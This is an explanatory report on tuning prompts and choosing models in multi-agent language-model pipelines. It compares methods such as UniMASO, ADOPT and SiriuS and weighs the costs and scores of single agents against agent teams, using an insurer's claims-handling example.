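A prompt that suits one model may not suit its replacement, which is a reason to choose prompts and models together. Cai and colleagues do this with UniMASO. In each round, a language model proposes new prompts and models for an agent. Another model compares these candidates with the current version on the agent's own output, the outputs of the agents that use it, and the final answer. UniMASO keeps the candidates that balance quality and cost well, then coordinates the changes across the agents.

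The table shows average scores on five benchmarks. Costs are in millions of tokens, weighted by each model's price.

| System | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Single DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent, tuned prompt | 68.25 | 30.65 |
| Team with DeepSeek-V4-Pro in every role, tuned prompts | 69.79 | 208.28 |
| Team with prompts tuned first and models chosen afterward | 66.39 | 64.15 |
| Team with prompts and models chosen together | **70.40** | 30.92 |

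Choosing the models after the prompts, rather than choosing both together, gave lower scores on all five benchmarks and doubled the cost. Cai and colleagues suggest that the prompts suited the original models better than their replacements. But nine other settings of the joint method scored anywhere from 66.9 to 70.1, which makes the comparison less decisive. The details of the search can matter nearly as much as whether it is joint.

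UniMASO doesn't need correct answers during the search. It used 50 questions from each test set, without their answers, but this probably didn't raise its accuracy much. When Cai and colleagues tuned the system on a different set of math problems, its accuracy fell only from 82.4% to 81.3%.

Other settings depend on each other too. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic, 2026) tested a system that divides questions between a small local model and a larger one. The best number of retrieved passages rose from 5 to 15 when the system sent more of the questions to the small model.

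If the models are fixed, a builder can still tune the prompts jointly. *ADOPT* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from cases where the final answer is wrong. A language model generates an explanation of the error and a corrected output for each step. These corrected outputs serve as examples for writing several new prompts for each step, and a search then tests combinations of the new prompts on the whole pipeline. The method needs reference answers only for the pipeline's final output.

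Automatic tuning can also break a handoff between agents. In *Control-Data Flow Separation* (2026), an optimizer rewrote the prompts of agents that review research papers. After five rounds, it had deleted the instructions for producing JSON and added more advice on reviewing. Without the JSON, the lead agent was never notified that a reviewer had finished, so the pipeline never ended. A builder can prevent this by keeping format instructions in a part of the prompt that the optimizer can't edit.

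Correcting the component that causes the most failures can also backfire. In *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, Yoon and Kim (2026) studied a four-step customer service pipeline for a shop. Using oracle substitution, they found that the router, which chooses the next tool, caused the most harm. But adding five corrected examples to the router's prompt made the system worse with two of the three models they tried. Adding examples to the first step, which rewrites the customer's request, worked better with all three. Upgrading the router's model made almost no difference.

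Yoon and Kim hypothesize that later steps adapt to the router's usual errors, but the steps weren't trained together, so it isn't clear how they would have adapted. Whatever the explanation, finding the weakest component doesn't tell a builder how to fix it.

A builder with access to a model's weights can also train it on the input it will receive in use. Lee and colleagues describe a method called SiriuS, which runs the whole system, keeps the successful runs, and fine-tunes each component on its own inputs and outputs from those runs. The insurer's analyst would learn from reader B's actual notes, including their field errors, instead of from perfect ones. When a run fails, SiriuS tries again with feedback from another agent, which should keep some of the harder claims in the training data.

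### What the methods need, and what happens when a model changes

| Method | Correct final answers? | Runs of the system | Access to weights? | After replacing a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimas | Yes | About 200 to 2,000 in the experiments | Only to fine-tune a component | Collect new pairs, update the scores and tune again |
| SCOPE | Yes | $2 to $30 worth in the experiments | No | Search again, keeping results for systems without the old model |
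| UniMASO | Only for the final test | Three rounds, using 50 cases per task | No | Choose prompts and models again |
| ADOPT | Yes | Repeated batches of 50 cases | No | Retest the prompts and retune if necessary |
| Fine-tuning on real outputs | Yes | Enough for a training set | Yes | Collect new outputs and retrain |

Optimas also needs computing power for its scores. Training and tuning typically took two to eight hours on a machine with eight high-end graphics processors.

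Fine-tuning ties a builder most closely to the current models. If a supplier withdraws the analyst's model, the insurer has to train a new one. If the reader changes, the analyst may receive notes unlike those it trained on.

Prompts are easier to carry over, especially to a stronger model. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* cites earlier findings that prompts from small models worked on larger ones, but did worse the other way around. A new model's output format can still break the next step, so Gravara and colleagues call for stable interfaces between steps.

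### When to use one model for every step

Using one model throughout makes sense if the insurer handles few claims, or has too few with known outcomes to tell which combination is best. The loss in accuracy may be small. In the experiments by Cai and colleagues, the team with DeepSeek-V4-Pro in every role scored only 0.6 points lower than the mixed team. Mixing mainly helped by cutting the running cost by 85%.

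That saving matters only with enough queries. SCOPE's $30 search for the database task saved $22.70 per 1,000 queries, so it would pay for itself after about 1,300 queries. The searches for the other two tasks would pay for themselves after about 1,200 and 500. These figures leave out the engineers' time and the cost of preparing cases with known answers. At the database task's price, an insurer with 200 claims a month would spend less than $5 a month using GPT-5.2 for every step, so a search would hardly be worthwhile.

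The builder should still choose the single model by testing candidates end to end. GPT-5.2 was the most expensive of the 23 models that Huang and colleagues used, but cheap mixtures beat it on all three tasks.

A strong model may not need a team. The single DeepSeek agent with a tuned prompt cost about the same as UniMASO's mixed team and beat it on two of the five benchmarks, although its average score was 2 points lower. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compares single agents with teams using two newer models, GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Each setup built 50 web applications from written specifications, at either medium or maximum reasoning effort. In a team, a lead agent could delegate work to up to five others at a time. The table shows the share of tests passed, the average cost per application and the median time.

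| Model and effort | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | 77.6%, $1.22, 12 min | 84.9%, $3.07, 12 min |
| GPT 6 Sol, maximum | 89.0%, $4.82, 38 min | 90.4%, $8.54, 28 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5%, $4.08, 20 min | 91.2%, $9.10, 27 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8%, $23.77, 75 min | 93.2%, $122, 174 min |

Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents, mostly because each additional agent rereads the specification and its own earlier work at every call. Only Sol's 7.3-point gain at medium effort was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 12.4). Switching to a stronger model was at least as effective, since a single Opus agent at medium effort scored slightly higher than Sol's best team for less than half the cost.

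Vals AI ran each setup only once, on one kind of task. It compared teams of agents with single agents and didn't test which model should do which step. An insurer that has to explain its decisions may still want a separate note, decision and letter for each claim, and it can use the same model for all three.
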